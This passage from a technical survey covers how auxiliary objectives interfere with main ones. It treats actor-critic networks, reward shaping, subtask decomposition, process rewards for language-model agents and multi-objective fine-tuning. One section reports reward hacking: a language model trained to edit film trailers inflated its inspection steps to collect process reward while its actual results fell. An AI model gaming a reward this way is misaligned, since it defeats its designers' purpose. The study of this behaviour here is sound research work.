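The gain came partly from less interference and partly from training the critic more times on the same data, which PPO with a shared network cannot do without overtraining the actor. Some interference seems to remain, since the agents did worse when the auxiliary phases came too often.

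Raileanu and Fergus changed the auxiliary task instead. Their actor's network predicts the *advantage* of an action, meaning how much more reward it brings than the agent's usual behaviour would, and a separate network predicts the values. In the Ninja example, moving right can have a similar advantage in both levels even though their values differ. Predicting advantages gave the actor useful gradients and improved its results on new levels. Garcin and colleagues later found that adding advantage prediction made no noticeable difference, so its benefit may also depend on the setup.

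The critic still influences the actor when they have separate networks. In the table above, the actor's features contained 37% more information about values after the separation, although the value loss could no longer train them. Garcin and colleagues traced this increase to the data. The critic's predictions affect which actions the training program reinforces, which in turn affects the situations the agent visits. With a separate critic, the agent visited situations that contained more information about their value, and the actor extracted about the same fraction of that information as before.

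This influence generally made performance worse. Some extra objectives improved the critic's predictions but still kept the agent from finding the best behaviour. A stop-gradient between the networks would not help, because the influence passes through the agent's actions.

### Modules that discard what later ones need

In actor-critic agents the component sits beside the main output, but when engineers divide a network into successive modules and train each on its own loss, every later module depends on what the earlier ones pass on. In *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021) studied why such networks usually do worse than networks trained end to end. They gave each module a small classifier, trained each module through its classifier to recognize CIFAR-10 images, and blocked all gradients between modules.

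Each module's loss rewards features that allow correct classification immediately. A simple classifier was much more accurate using the first module's features than using those at the same depth of an ordinary network. But later modules added little, and the ordinary network overtook the divided one at greater depth. With 16 modules, the final error was 24.59%, compared with 7.37% for end-to-end training.

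To find out what had gone wrong, Wang and colleagues estimated how much information each layer's features retained. They trained one network to reconstruct the image from the features and another to classify the image using the same features. In the ordinary network, the features gradually lost detail about the image but kept the information needed to classify it, whereas in the divided network, the first few modules lost both.

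Training a module to reduce its own loss can make the whole network less accurate. Suppose the right label is 1 exactly when two bits differ, and the input also contains a third bit that matches the label 80% of the time. A first module that can only weight its inputs separately gains nothing from the first two bits, so its loss favours passing on the third. A later module might have been able to compare the first two bits and get every answer right, but if the first module has discarded them, the later one can't do better than 80%.

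Gradient surgery would not help here because the cause is not gradient conflict, just as it was not in the language models that Moon and colleagues cut into blocks. Wang and colleagues instead changed what the early modules are trained to do. They added a second term to each local loss, which rewards features from which a small decoder can reconstruct the module's input image. They also replaced the simple classifiers with a contrastive loss, which brings images of the same class closer together. The table shows the test error on CIFAR-10.

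| Number of modules | Classification loss only | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (end to end) | 7.37% | – |
| 2 | 10.30% | 7.76% |
| 4 | 16.07% | 8.58% |
| 8 | 21.19% | 11.13% |
| 16 | 24.59% | 12.75% |

The extra computation required by the reconstruction term does not explain the improvement. In a deeper network with 16 modules, spending that computation on more layers instead reduced the error only from 18.92% to 17.35%, while the new loss reduced it to 9.90%. Early modules did best with a low weight on classification and later ones with a higher weight, which makes sense if most of the classification should happen later in the network.

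With only two modules, training them separately barely affected accuracy. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the two-module network had an error of 21.85%, compared with 22.03% for end-to-end training, and needed about 39% less memory. With more modules, the error remained higher than with end-to-end training, because reconstruction does not fully replace a gradient from the final output. Reconstruction encourages a module to keep any detail of the image, whereas that gradient would have shown which details the later modules could use.

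## When do rewards for subgoals undercut the final outcome?

An agent may take hundreds of actions before it receives the reward that designers care about. Designers often add rewards for subgoals along the way so that the agent has earlier feedback to learn from. In work on language models, a reward for intermediate steps is called a *process reward*, and a reward for the final result is called an *outcome reward*.

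A subgoal reward can speed up learning, but it can also make the wrong behaviour earn more reward than the right behaviour. This provably cannot happen for one class of subgoal rewards.

### A bonus that the agent can collect in a loop

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a bicycle on a road that has four positions in a row and a goal beyond the fourth. Each move between positions loses 1 point and the move to the goal earns 100, so the direct trip from position 1 earns 97.

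Suppose designers add a bonus of 3 for each forward move between positions. The direct trip now earns 106. But moving back and then forward again earns −1 + 2 = 1, so the agent does best by repeating this detour and never arriving. Something similar happened in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for driving a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

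Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. Designers give each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and reward a move from s to s′ with an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount factor γ sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, and it is 1 in the bicycle example. This method is called *potential-based shaping*.

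Let the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and let the goal also have a potential of 9. A forward move still earns a bonus of 3, but a backward move now loses an extra 3 points. The detour earns −4 + 2 = −2, the same as it earned without the bonus. Every trip from position 1 to the goal earns 9 extra points, however many detours it includes.

In general, the potentials of all the states in between cancel. Over a run of T steps from s₀ to s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

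γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The agent does not choose where it starts, and the first term vanishes if designers set the potential to zero wherever a run ends. They must also do this for runs that end because time is up, or the agent may gain by ending in a state with high potential.

The formula also needs the factor γ. If γ = 0.9 and the bonus were Φ(s′) − Φ(s), moving from position 1 to position 2 and back would add 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3 in bonuses, because the penalty comes a step later and is discounted. With the correct formula, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the forward move adds 2.7 and the backward move subtracts 3, which discounting reduces to 2.7, so the loop adds nothing.

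Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping never changes which policy (rule for choosing actions) is best. The proof uses Q(s, a), the total reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. With shaping, this value becomes

Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The potential lowers the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

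They also showed that only bonuses of this form are guaranteed to be harmless, unless designers know more about the environment. Other bonuses may still be harmless in particular cases.

### What a potential can and cannot do

Multiplying a potential by a weight gives another potential, so in theory no weight on this kind of bonus can do harm. A fixed loss weight has no such guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based and ordinary bonuses for a humanoid robot. The potential-based ones sped up learning only slightly, but their weight needed much less careful tuning, which fits the theory.

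Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that starts with the potentials as its initial estimates of Q makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives the bonuses. A potential is therefore a first guess about how good each state is, which experience can later correct. As Klassen notes, the ideal potential would be the true value of each state, but designers who knew those values would have little need to train the agent.

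Potentials can also reward subgoals that the agent must reach in order. In one of the original experiments, an agent had to collect four flags in a grid before going to the goal. One potential was

Φ(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) t,

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal. If t is 40, each flag raises the potential by 8. The state has to include n, because the agent's position alone does not show whether it has already collected a flag. If it could drop a flag and pick it up again, it would lose 8 points and then regain them.

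### Sub-agents whose rewards add up to the total

Even when subgoal rewards add up exactly to what the designers want, an agent can choose the wrong actions if separate parts of it each learn from a different reward. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied an agent made of several sub-agents, each with its own reward. Each sub-agent estimates how much of its own reward will follow from each action. A central arbitrator adds the estimates and takes the action with the highest sum.

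The result depends on how the sub-agents predict later actions. Under *Q-learning*, each one computes its estimates as if it alone will choose what happens next. Under *Sarsa*, it learns from the actions that the whole agent really takes. Russell and Zimdars showed that Sarsa leads to the best overall policy, while separate Q-learning can lead to a worse one. (Sarsa's estimates also reflect any random exploration, so exploration has to fade for the result to be exactly optimal.)

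*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple case in which separate Q-learning fails. Suppose a robot can deliver coffee for a reward of 3, deliver mail for a reward of 1, or wait. Either delivery ends the run, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. One sub-agent receives the coffee reward and the other receives the mail reward.

| Action | Coffee estimate | Mail estimate | Sum | True value |
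|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Deliver mail | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 2.7 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

The coffee estimate for waiting is 2.7 because the robot could deliver coffee on the next step, and the mail estimate is 0.9 because it could deliver mail instead. The robot cannot do both, but the arbitrator adds the two estimates and selects waiting. The same thing happens at every step, so the robot waits forever and earns nothing.

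The mistake is to add up the sub-agents' separate best cases, which can never be less than the best joint case:

Σ max Q_j ≥ max Σ Q_j.

The two sides differ when the sub-agents favour different actions. The robot would start delivering coffee if the coffee reward counted more than three times as much, but then the rewards would no longer add up to the right total. It is better for each sub-agent to estimate its reward from the action the arbitrator would choose next. If that action is to deliver coffee, the mail estimate for waiting falls to zero, the sum falls to 2.7, and the robot delivers the coffee at once.

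In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues proved that this correction leads to the best overall policy when the agent stores its estimates in a table and tries every action often enough. They also observed the original failure in a small grid world. An agent with separate Q-learning reached the cell directly below a treasure worth 15 points, then kept moving into a wall until the run ended. It did this because taking the treasure would have ended the run, and the sub-agent for gold still predicted a reward from gold elsewhere on the map. An agent with corrected estimates learned the best route.

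Separate Q-learning doesn't always cause problems. Laroche and colleagues proved that an agent cannot get stuck in this way if no action is worse for any sub-agent than losing a turn. This condition may hold when each sub-agent is responsible for progress on its own task, but it rarely holds in navigation, where a step towards one goal often leads away from another. In a simplified Pac-Man game, separate Q-learning did about as well as the corrected version, but it became very unstable when the experimenters added noise.

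The correction also makes it harder for sub-agents to ignore most of the state, which is one of their attractions. A sub-agent that does so may be unable to predict what the whole agent will do. Laroche and colleagues' guarantee that their corrected version works applies only when every sub-agent sees the full state.

### Subtasks that ignore what comes next

Sub-agents can also take turns, with each completing a subtask before the next begins. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, distinguishes two standards for such a system:

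- *Hierarchical optimality*: the system earns the highest total reward possible with the given division into subtasks.
- *Recursive optimality*: the policy for each subtask is the best one for that subtask, given the policies for the smaller subtasks it uses.

A system can be recursively optimal without being hierarchically optimal. In Dietterich's example, a robot has to leave one room by either of two doors and then reach a goal in the next room. These are separate subtasks, and the robot loses 1 point for each move. If both doors count equally as exits, the robot learns to take the nearer one.

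The goal is 2 moves from the far side of the upper door and 6 from the far side of the lower door. Suppose the robot needs 3 moves to get through the upper door and 1 to get through the lower one. It takes the lower door because it is the faster exit, and reaches the goal in 7 moves, although the upper route would have taken only 5. The policy for each subtask is optimal for that subtask, but the exit subtask is defined without regard to where the robot ends up.

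This is the same problem as in the house and stairs example, and it has a known solution. Designers can give the exit subtask a final reward of −2 for leaving by the upper door and −6 for leaving by the lower one, which are the values of those exits to the rest of the task. The best policy for leaving the room is then also part of the best overall policy.

These exit rewards resemble potentials, but a bad guess can do more harm. Potentials cancel, so guessing them badly can slow learning but doesn't change which policy is best. The subtask ends at the exit, so nothing cancels the exit reward, and a bad guess can send the robot through the wrong door even after unlimited training. Dean and Lin's method starts with guesses and corrects them repeatedly, but Dietterich notes that this can take as long as solving the whole problem without subtasks.

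Dietterich's own experiments used a simpler rule that gave an exit reward of 0 for ending a subtask in a goal state and a large penalty, such as −100, for ending it anywhere else. This worked well, but only if the goal states were chosen correctly. Suppose the robot can also move back into the first room, and the second subtask counts as complete when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the second room. From most positions a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back and forth between the rooms forever.

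Designers may still prefer recursive optimality because it lets them train a subtask without considering where it will be used, and then reuse it. Dietterich's method also learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning when subtasks could ignore irrelevant parts of the state. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012) note in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* that ignoring the values of a subtask's different exits risks bad behaviour, but representing them can require information about everything that comes later. They show that a system can often avoid both problems by building the exit values from estimates that higher-level tasks already use.

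### A process reward that rose while results fell

Language-model agents have a similar problem when they receive rewards both for individual steps and for the finished work. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5-9B, a language model that can also process images, to edit film trailers. There were four types of task:

- *Content Selection*: choose which shots to use.
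- *Narrative Sequencing*: put the chosen shots in order.
- *Rough Cut*: decide where each shot begins and ends.
- *Fine Cut*: add dialogue, music and transitions.

The model trained for 50 updates on 716 tasks from 43 films. In each update it made eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. An attempt could last up to 100 turns, in which the model inspected footage, used editing tools and wrote its result to a file.

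Depending on the type of task, the outcome reward came from comparing the result with the real trailer, from a second language model acting as a judge, or from both. For the process reward, a different judge scored each turn. A turn earned +1 for new and relevant information, a verified correction, or an edit that clearly advanced the task. Routine work earned 0 and errors earned −1.

The training program reinforced turn t of an attempt in proportion to

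A_outcome + λ A_process,t.

A_outcome measures how the attempt's result compares with the other seven, and A_process,t measures how the turn's score compares with the same turn in the other attempts. λ stayed at 0.5 in one run, while in another it was 0.5 until update 20, fell to zero by update 30, and stayed there. The table shows average scores on 81 new tasks from six other films, with four attempts per task, and the share of attempts that hit a limit such as the maximum number of turns.

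| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Process reward, fixed weight | 0.482 | 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Process reward, decaying weight | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

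With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. The final model used 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52 after training on the outcome reward alone, and often ran out of turns before submitting anything. On Content Selection, it scored worse than the untrained model and barely better than the 0.478 it would have scored by selecting every shot.

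Zhao and colleagues call this *reward hacking*, meaning that a model increases its reward in a way that defeats the designers' purpose. They suggest that inspecting footage and reasoning at length helped at first, but that the model later overused both. The judge's rules may have contributed, because a valid output file earned no credit by itself. Another look at the footage could therefore score +1, while writing down the answer scored 0.

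The fixed weight did help on Fine Cut, scoring 0.239 compared with 0.201 for the outcome reward alone. Fine Cut is the longest task, and the untrained model's attempts at it had a more even mix of good and bad turns than its attempts at the other tasks. The outcome reward gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, so it cannot separate good turns from bad ones. The process reward had less to add on the three shorter tasks. Zhao and colleagues also cite a proof by Sullivan and Koller (2025) that, under mild assumptions, this kind of outcome-only training already contains an implicit process reward.

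Decaying the weight kept the benefit on Fine Cut and removed most of the harm elsewhere. It scored slightly lower than the outcome reward on Content Selection and Rough Cut, and most of its overall advantage came from Fine Cut. As in the one-parameter example, the auxiliary objective seems to have helped early and hurt later. Once λ reaches zero, the process reward affects the result only through its earlier effect on the parameters.

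The program rescaled the process scores at each turn to a standard spread, so the effect of a fixed λ did not weaken by itself as training went on, and even small differences between attempts could have a large effect. The proof about potentials did not apply, because the judge's scores were not differences in potential. Even if they had been, they would not have cancelled, because the program credited each turn only with its own score. Potentials cancel only when each step also receives credit for the bonuses and penalties that follow it.

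The comparison between fixed and decaying weights is fairly clean, because the decaying-weight run started from the fixed-weight run's parameters at update 20. But each method had only one training run, and Zhao and colleagues chose when to decay the weight after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong. They also tried only one fixed weight. A smaller one might have helped on Fine Cut without causing so many unfinished attempts, so the study does not show that a process reward has to decay.

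More detailed feedback did not always improve the model. Zhao and colleagues also trained it, without any reward, to match the word-by-word predictions of a copy that had extra information. Its overall score was 0.277, slightly below the untrained model's, when the copy had reference answers, and 0.044 when the copy had suggestions for each turn.

### Where process rewards helped

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found a clearer benefit. They trained small language models, with 100 million parameters, on artificial arithmetic problems. Because a program generated each problem from a known chain of calculations, it could check every step of a model's solution exactly. The reward was

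R = α R_outcome + (1 − α) R_process,

where R_outcome is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and R_process is the fraction of the required steps that were correct.

The models trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations. On harder problems, with 15 to 20, adding the process reward raised the share solved at the first attempt by 4–5%. A good balance was α = 0.2, which gives the process reward four times the weight of the outcome reward, so a large weight on process is not harmful in itself.

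Unlike in the video-editing study, extra steps earned no reward. R_process counts each required step once and cannot exceed 1, so a model cannot increase it by repeating a check or lengthening the solution. Exact checking also made steps that only looked useful less likely to earn reward.

The other difference is that Zhang and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if the final answer and every required step were correct. Correct steps were therefore part of the main objective, so the process reward was not purely auxiliary. Their result does not show whether the process reward would have helped if only the final answer had mattered.

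A stricter rule gave the outcome reward only if every step was correct. Under the weighted sum with α = 0.2, a solution with nine of ten steps right and a wrong answer earns 0.72, while a right answer with no valid steps earns 0.2. Under the strict rule, both earn nothing. This rule also improved results, and it removes the incentive to collect process reward instead of finishing the problem. But it gives no partial credit, so the model would learn little from tasks it almost never completes.

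Process rewards have also helped on longer tasks that can't be checked exactly. Zhao and colleagues cite *ProgRM* and *GUI-Shepherd* (both 2025), in which agents that operate computer interfaces did better with step-by-step progress signals than with outcome rewards alone. A progress signal can work much like a potential if the penalty for losing ground equals the reward for gaining it. If it rewards only the gains, an agent can undo its work, redo it and collect the reward again, like the bicycle on its detours.

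## Why do some objectives of a language model improve while others decline?

In the video-editing study, the process reward kept rising while the results got worse. One reward can also rise while another falls when both score the same finished answer, for instance when designers want a language model to solve problems both correctly and briefly. Lu and Jiang (2026) call this pattern *cross-objective interference* in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*. They count an objective as affected if it falls from its peak by more than 15% of its range, and by more than random fluctuation would explain, while another objective improves.

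### Shorter answers and lower accuracy

Lu and Jiang trained language models by reinforcement learning on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Each response earned three rewards of 0 or 1:

- *Accuracy*: the final answer is correct.
- *Clarity*: the response marks its final answer and sets out its reasoning in steps.
- *Conciseness*: the response is shorter than the average of all training responses so far.

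Accuracy was the main objective, and two others were auxiliary. The experiments covered nine existing methods of combining the objectives, including a plain sum with equal weights, MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy rose and then fell under eight of the methods, and the model never learned the task under the ninth. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with the same training procedure, accuracy fell only under the plain sum. Among larger models, accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B-Base but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B-Base.

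Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with one reward, so they also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each reward alone.

| Rewards | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 113 |

Joint training therefore caused negative transfer on the main objective, although the model still scored far better than its 0.020 before training.

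Accuracy probably declined because responses became too short to work the problems out. Two of the nine methods kept accuracy at 0.44 on this model, and their responses were several times as long as those under the plain sum. Qwen3-8B-Base, which kept improving, still used about 650 tokens per response at the end, while four other models of similar size had fallen to about 100. The conciseness reward probably made this worse, because its threshold fell as responses got shorter. A fixed length limit might have reduced accuracy less.

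### The covariance law

Gradient conflict does not explain well why some objectives decline. The cosine similarities between the objectives' gradients were mostly positive or zero, and they approached zero as training went on. Lu and Jiang therefore look at the model's outputs instead of its parameters.

For a given prompt, the model assigns each possible response y a probability p(y). Let s(y) be the combined score, such as a weighted sum of the rewards. An idealized training step chooses new probabilities that raise the expected score, minus a KL penalty of weight 1/η for moving away from the old ones. The solution is

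p_new(y) = p(y) exp(η s(y)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For small η, the exponential is about 1 + η s(y) and Z is about 1 + η s̄, where s̄ is the average score. This gives

p_new(y) ≈ p(y) [1 + η (s(y) − s̄)].

Responses with above-average scores become more likely. To find the effect on one objective, multiply by its reward r_m(y) and add up over all responses. Its expected reward changes by about

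η Cov(r_m, s).

The *covariance* Cov(r_m, s) is the average of (r_m − r̄_m)(s − s̄) over the model's own responses. To first order, an objective therefore improves if responses with high combined scores also tend to do well on that objective, and declines if they tend to do badly. With many prompts, the covariance is computed for each prompt and then averaged.

If the score is a weighted sum of the rewards with weights λ_j, then

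Cov(r_m, s) = Σ_j λ_j Cov(r_m, r_j).

One term of this sum is λ_m times the variance of the objective's own reward, which is never negative. An objective declines only if negative covariances with the other rewards outweigh that term.

Suppose a model earns graded rewards between 0 and 1 for accuracy and conciseness, each with weight 0.5. Accuracy has a variance of 0.04, conciseness has a variance of 0.16, and the covariance between them is −0.06. Their covariances with the score are

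- accuracy: 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × (−0.06) = −0.01
- conciseness: 0.5 × (−0.06) + 0.5 × 0.16 = +0.05.

Accuracy falls and conciseness rises, while the combined score improves by 0.02η. Accuracy falls because its reward varies less between responses, so it has less influence on which responses score well. Both objectives would improve if accuracy had between 60% and about 73% of the total weight.

In this idealized step, the covariance plays the same role as the inner product of two gradients in ordinary training, but it does not depend on the units of the network's parameters.

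An objective whose reward doesn't vary has zero covariance with the score, whatever its weight. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, describe how this affects GRPO, a common training method that compares several answers to the same prompt. If all the answers earn the same reward, the prompt provides no gradient. Some tasks have many more such prompts than others and can stagnate even after designers raise their weights. *Multi-Task GRPO* gives more weight to weak or slowly improving tasks, and chooses prompts so that each task keeps its intended share of the prompts that provide a gradient. This raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 to 28 percentage points compared with ordinary GRPO. Because the method is designed to balance tasks, it would not favour a main objective that was already doing well.

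### Why the sign can change during training

The covariance is an average over the model's current responses, so its sign can change as training changes those responses. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base wrote 989 tokens per response and was nearly always wrong. If many long responses rambled without reaching an answer, the shorter ones would have been right more often, making the covariance between accuracy and conciseness positive. Once responses are short, the shortest may leave out necessary steps, which would make the covariance negative. In the example above, both objectives would improve if the covariance were +0.06 instead of −0.06.

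Accuracy can also go from improving to declining while the covariance between the two rewards stays the same. Suppose that covariance is only −0.01. With the variances above, accuracy has a covariance of +0.015 with the score, so it improves. If the model becomes more consistent and the variance of accuracy falls to 0.005, accuracy's covariance with the score becomes −0.0025 and accuracy starts to decline.

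Lu and Jiang saw covariances shrink in this way on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The covariance between accuracy and the score averaged 0.057 while accuracy was rising quickly and 0.009 after it levelled off. Kaufmann and colleagues (March 2026) instead classify pairs of rewards as aligned, orthogonal or in conflict before training.

### Declines that the law does not explain

The measured covariances explain some declines but not others. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, Lu and Jiang rewarded "helpfulness" by counting words, up to 150. The covariance between this reward and the score was negative for 42% of prompts, far more than for any other objective. Only helpfulness and conciseness declined, and conciseness had started at its maximum. But helpfulness fell by only 0.04, with a spread of 0.03 between runs. Its decline was also easy to predict, because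 one reward favoured longer responses and another favoured shorter ones.

On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36 even though almost no prompts had a negative covariance between accuracy and the score. The share of working programs on MBPP, a programming test, fell from 0.565 to 0.424 despite a positive average covariance. Lu and Jiang attribute such mismatches to the law describing only a single step. That can't be the whole explanation, because if accuracy had a positive covariance at every step and the law described each step well, accuracy would not have fallen.

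Averages over a whole run could hide a late change of sign. Real training also differs from the idealized step, which adjusts the responses to each prompt separately, because a network uses the same parameters for all prompts. If the model gets every answer to an easy problem right, accuracy does not vary there, and the update mainly favours shorter responses. The model could then also shorten its responses to harder problems that need longer ones. The experiments did not test this explanation.

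The law also does not explain why Qwen3 models did better than Qwen2.5 models. Lu and Jiang prove that training on the combined score converges well under certain conditions, including that the model already gives the best response enough probability. They suggest these conditions hold better for some models than others, but the relevant quantities are impractical to compute for language models. Their theorem is also about the combined score, which can rise while accuracy falls.

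### Raising the weight of an objective in trouble

The covariance law suggests a remedy, which Lu and Jiang call COVER. During training, the program keeps a running average c̄_m of the covariance between each reward and the strength with which training reinforces each response. If c̄_m is below a target c*_m, the program raises that objective's weight by

log λ_m ← log λ_m + η_λ (c*_m − c̄_m),

where η_λ is a small step size. Otherwise the weight stays the same. Weights never fall, though an objective's share of the total can. COVER needs no separate gradient for each objective, so it costs almost nothing.

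The table shows results on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base with different targets for accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Final conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 |
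| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 |

With the highest target, COVER recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to joint training, but conciseness fell somewhat. The covariance never reached any target of 0.20 or above, so the program raised the weight on accuracy at every step. COVER then works much like a schedule that steadily raises the main objective's weight. A fixed weight of 60% or 70% on accuracy might have done as well, but Lu and Jiang tested other fixed weights only on IFEval. There, fixing the weights at COVER's averages gave a slightly lower score than COVER for following instructions (0.676 compared with 0.714) but a slightly higher score for helpfulness.

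COVER helped most when an objective declined slowly. On MBPP it reduced the fall in working programs from 0.141 to 0.090, while conciseness dropped from 0.864 to 0.720. It could not prevent a collapse on XSum, a set of news articles to summarize. Summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and the score for covering the reference summary's content fell from about 0.24 to 0.05 with or without COVER. Nearly half of that score was lost within ten steps, before the weight could rise much.

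The best target also depended on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.299 to 0.449. A target of 0.40, which worked best on the smaller model, made the early fall larger on average, though its results varied widely between runs.

### Does reinforcement learning interfere less than supervised training?

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* that reinforcement learning interferes less with a model's other skills than *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic and code, either all mixed together or one after another. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

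| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| Supervised, mixed | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| Supervised, in stages | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| Reinforcement, mixed | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 |
| Reinforcement, in stages | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |

Supervised training caused problems only when the model was trained on tasks one after another. When Zhu and colleagues trained all of the model's parameters instead of small adapters, supervised training on the mixture raised the average score by 5.2 points, almost as much as training a separate model for each task (5.5 points). With 7 billion parameters, the model trained on the mixture did better than the separate models. Joint supervised training therefore caused little negative transfer, and the "conflict" in the title mostly refers to training in sequence.

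The largest drop was in logic, and forgetting does not explain it either. Logic was the last stage, so no later task could have overwritten it. Supervised training on logic alone had raised the score to 35.0, so the earlier stages must have left the model in a state from which it learned logic badly.

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference through the gradients that would make each answer more likely. Supervised training averages these gradients over the example answers. GRPO samples a group of answers from the model and multiplies each gradient by the answer's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so any part of the gradient shared by all the answers in the group cancels out.

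Suppose two answers to a mathematics problem have gradients (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0), and two answers to a science problem have gradients (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1). The first answer in each pair is right and the second is wrong, so their advantages are +1 and −1. GRPO weights each gradient by its advantage and averages the results, which gives (0, 1, 0) for mathematics and (0, 0, 1) for science. These two vectors are at right angles. Supervised training on the right answers would use (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

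Zhu and colleagues prove that the inner product of two tasks' expected gradients is at most M_i M_j in size for supervised training and V_i V_j for GRPO, where M is the length of the gradients on example answers and V is how much the gradients differ within a group. They measured gradient lengths of about 7 for supervised training and within-group differences of about 0.01 for GRPO. The total changes to the parameters were also much shorter with reinforcement learning (0.03 compared with 7.4), and changes from different tasks were almost exactly at right angles.

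### Testing the explanation

These bounds limit the size of the inner product but not its sign. A large positive inner product, like that of the supervised gradients in the example, means that the tasks help each other. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues prove that supervised gradients have a cosine close to 1 if different tasks share a dominant direction. Under that assumption, learning one task should reduce the supervised loss on the others, so the derivation does not explain why accuracy on them fell.

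The assumption of a large shared direction is also questionable for reinforcement learning. If answers are sampled exactly from the model's own probabilities, the expected value of their gradients is zero, because making some answers more likely must make others less likely. But Zhu and colleagues measured gradients about ten times as long as the differences within a group, which implies a large shared part. Their sampling settings, which favour likely words, may have produced this shared part.

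They also argue that gradients from different tasks should be nearly at right angles because the tasks' data are independent. Independent sampling makes the noise in two gradients unrelated, but the average gradients, which drive learning, can still agree or conflict.

A simpler possible explanation is that reinforcement learning preserved other skills mainly because it changed the model less. Supervised training used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, more than three times the rate for reinforcement learning, and mostly different training data. It moved the parameters about 250 times as far. Comparing the methods at equal distance from the original model, or at equal improvement on the trained task, would help separate the two explanations.

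Another test supports the practical finding that the reinforcement-learning changes were compatible. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each task, then added up the parameter changes. The combined model kept 94–95% of the separate models' performance when the copies were trained with reinforcement learning, but only 65–67% when they were trained with supervised training. Not every pair of tasks was compatible, however, as combining a model trained on logic games with one trained on mathematics lowered scores by 6.0 points on the games and 4.0 on mathematics.

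Training in stages can also fail with reinforcement learning. The model that Ding and colleagues trained lost almost nine points in mathematics as training moved on to other domains. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger losses from combining mathematics with open-ended chat. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 29.2 on chat tests after training on chat alone, and −0.1 after further training on mathematics (one of the tests allows negative scores). The same sequence lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's average by about 7 points.

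The choice of tasks may explain much of the disagreement. All four tasks in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* have answers that a program can check, whereas Cai and colleagues used a learned reward model to score chat. Reasoning skills that help with one checkable task may carry over to another more easily than to conversation.

### Gradient surgery one module at a time

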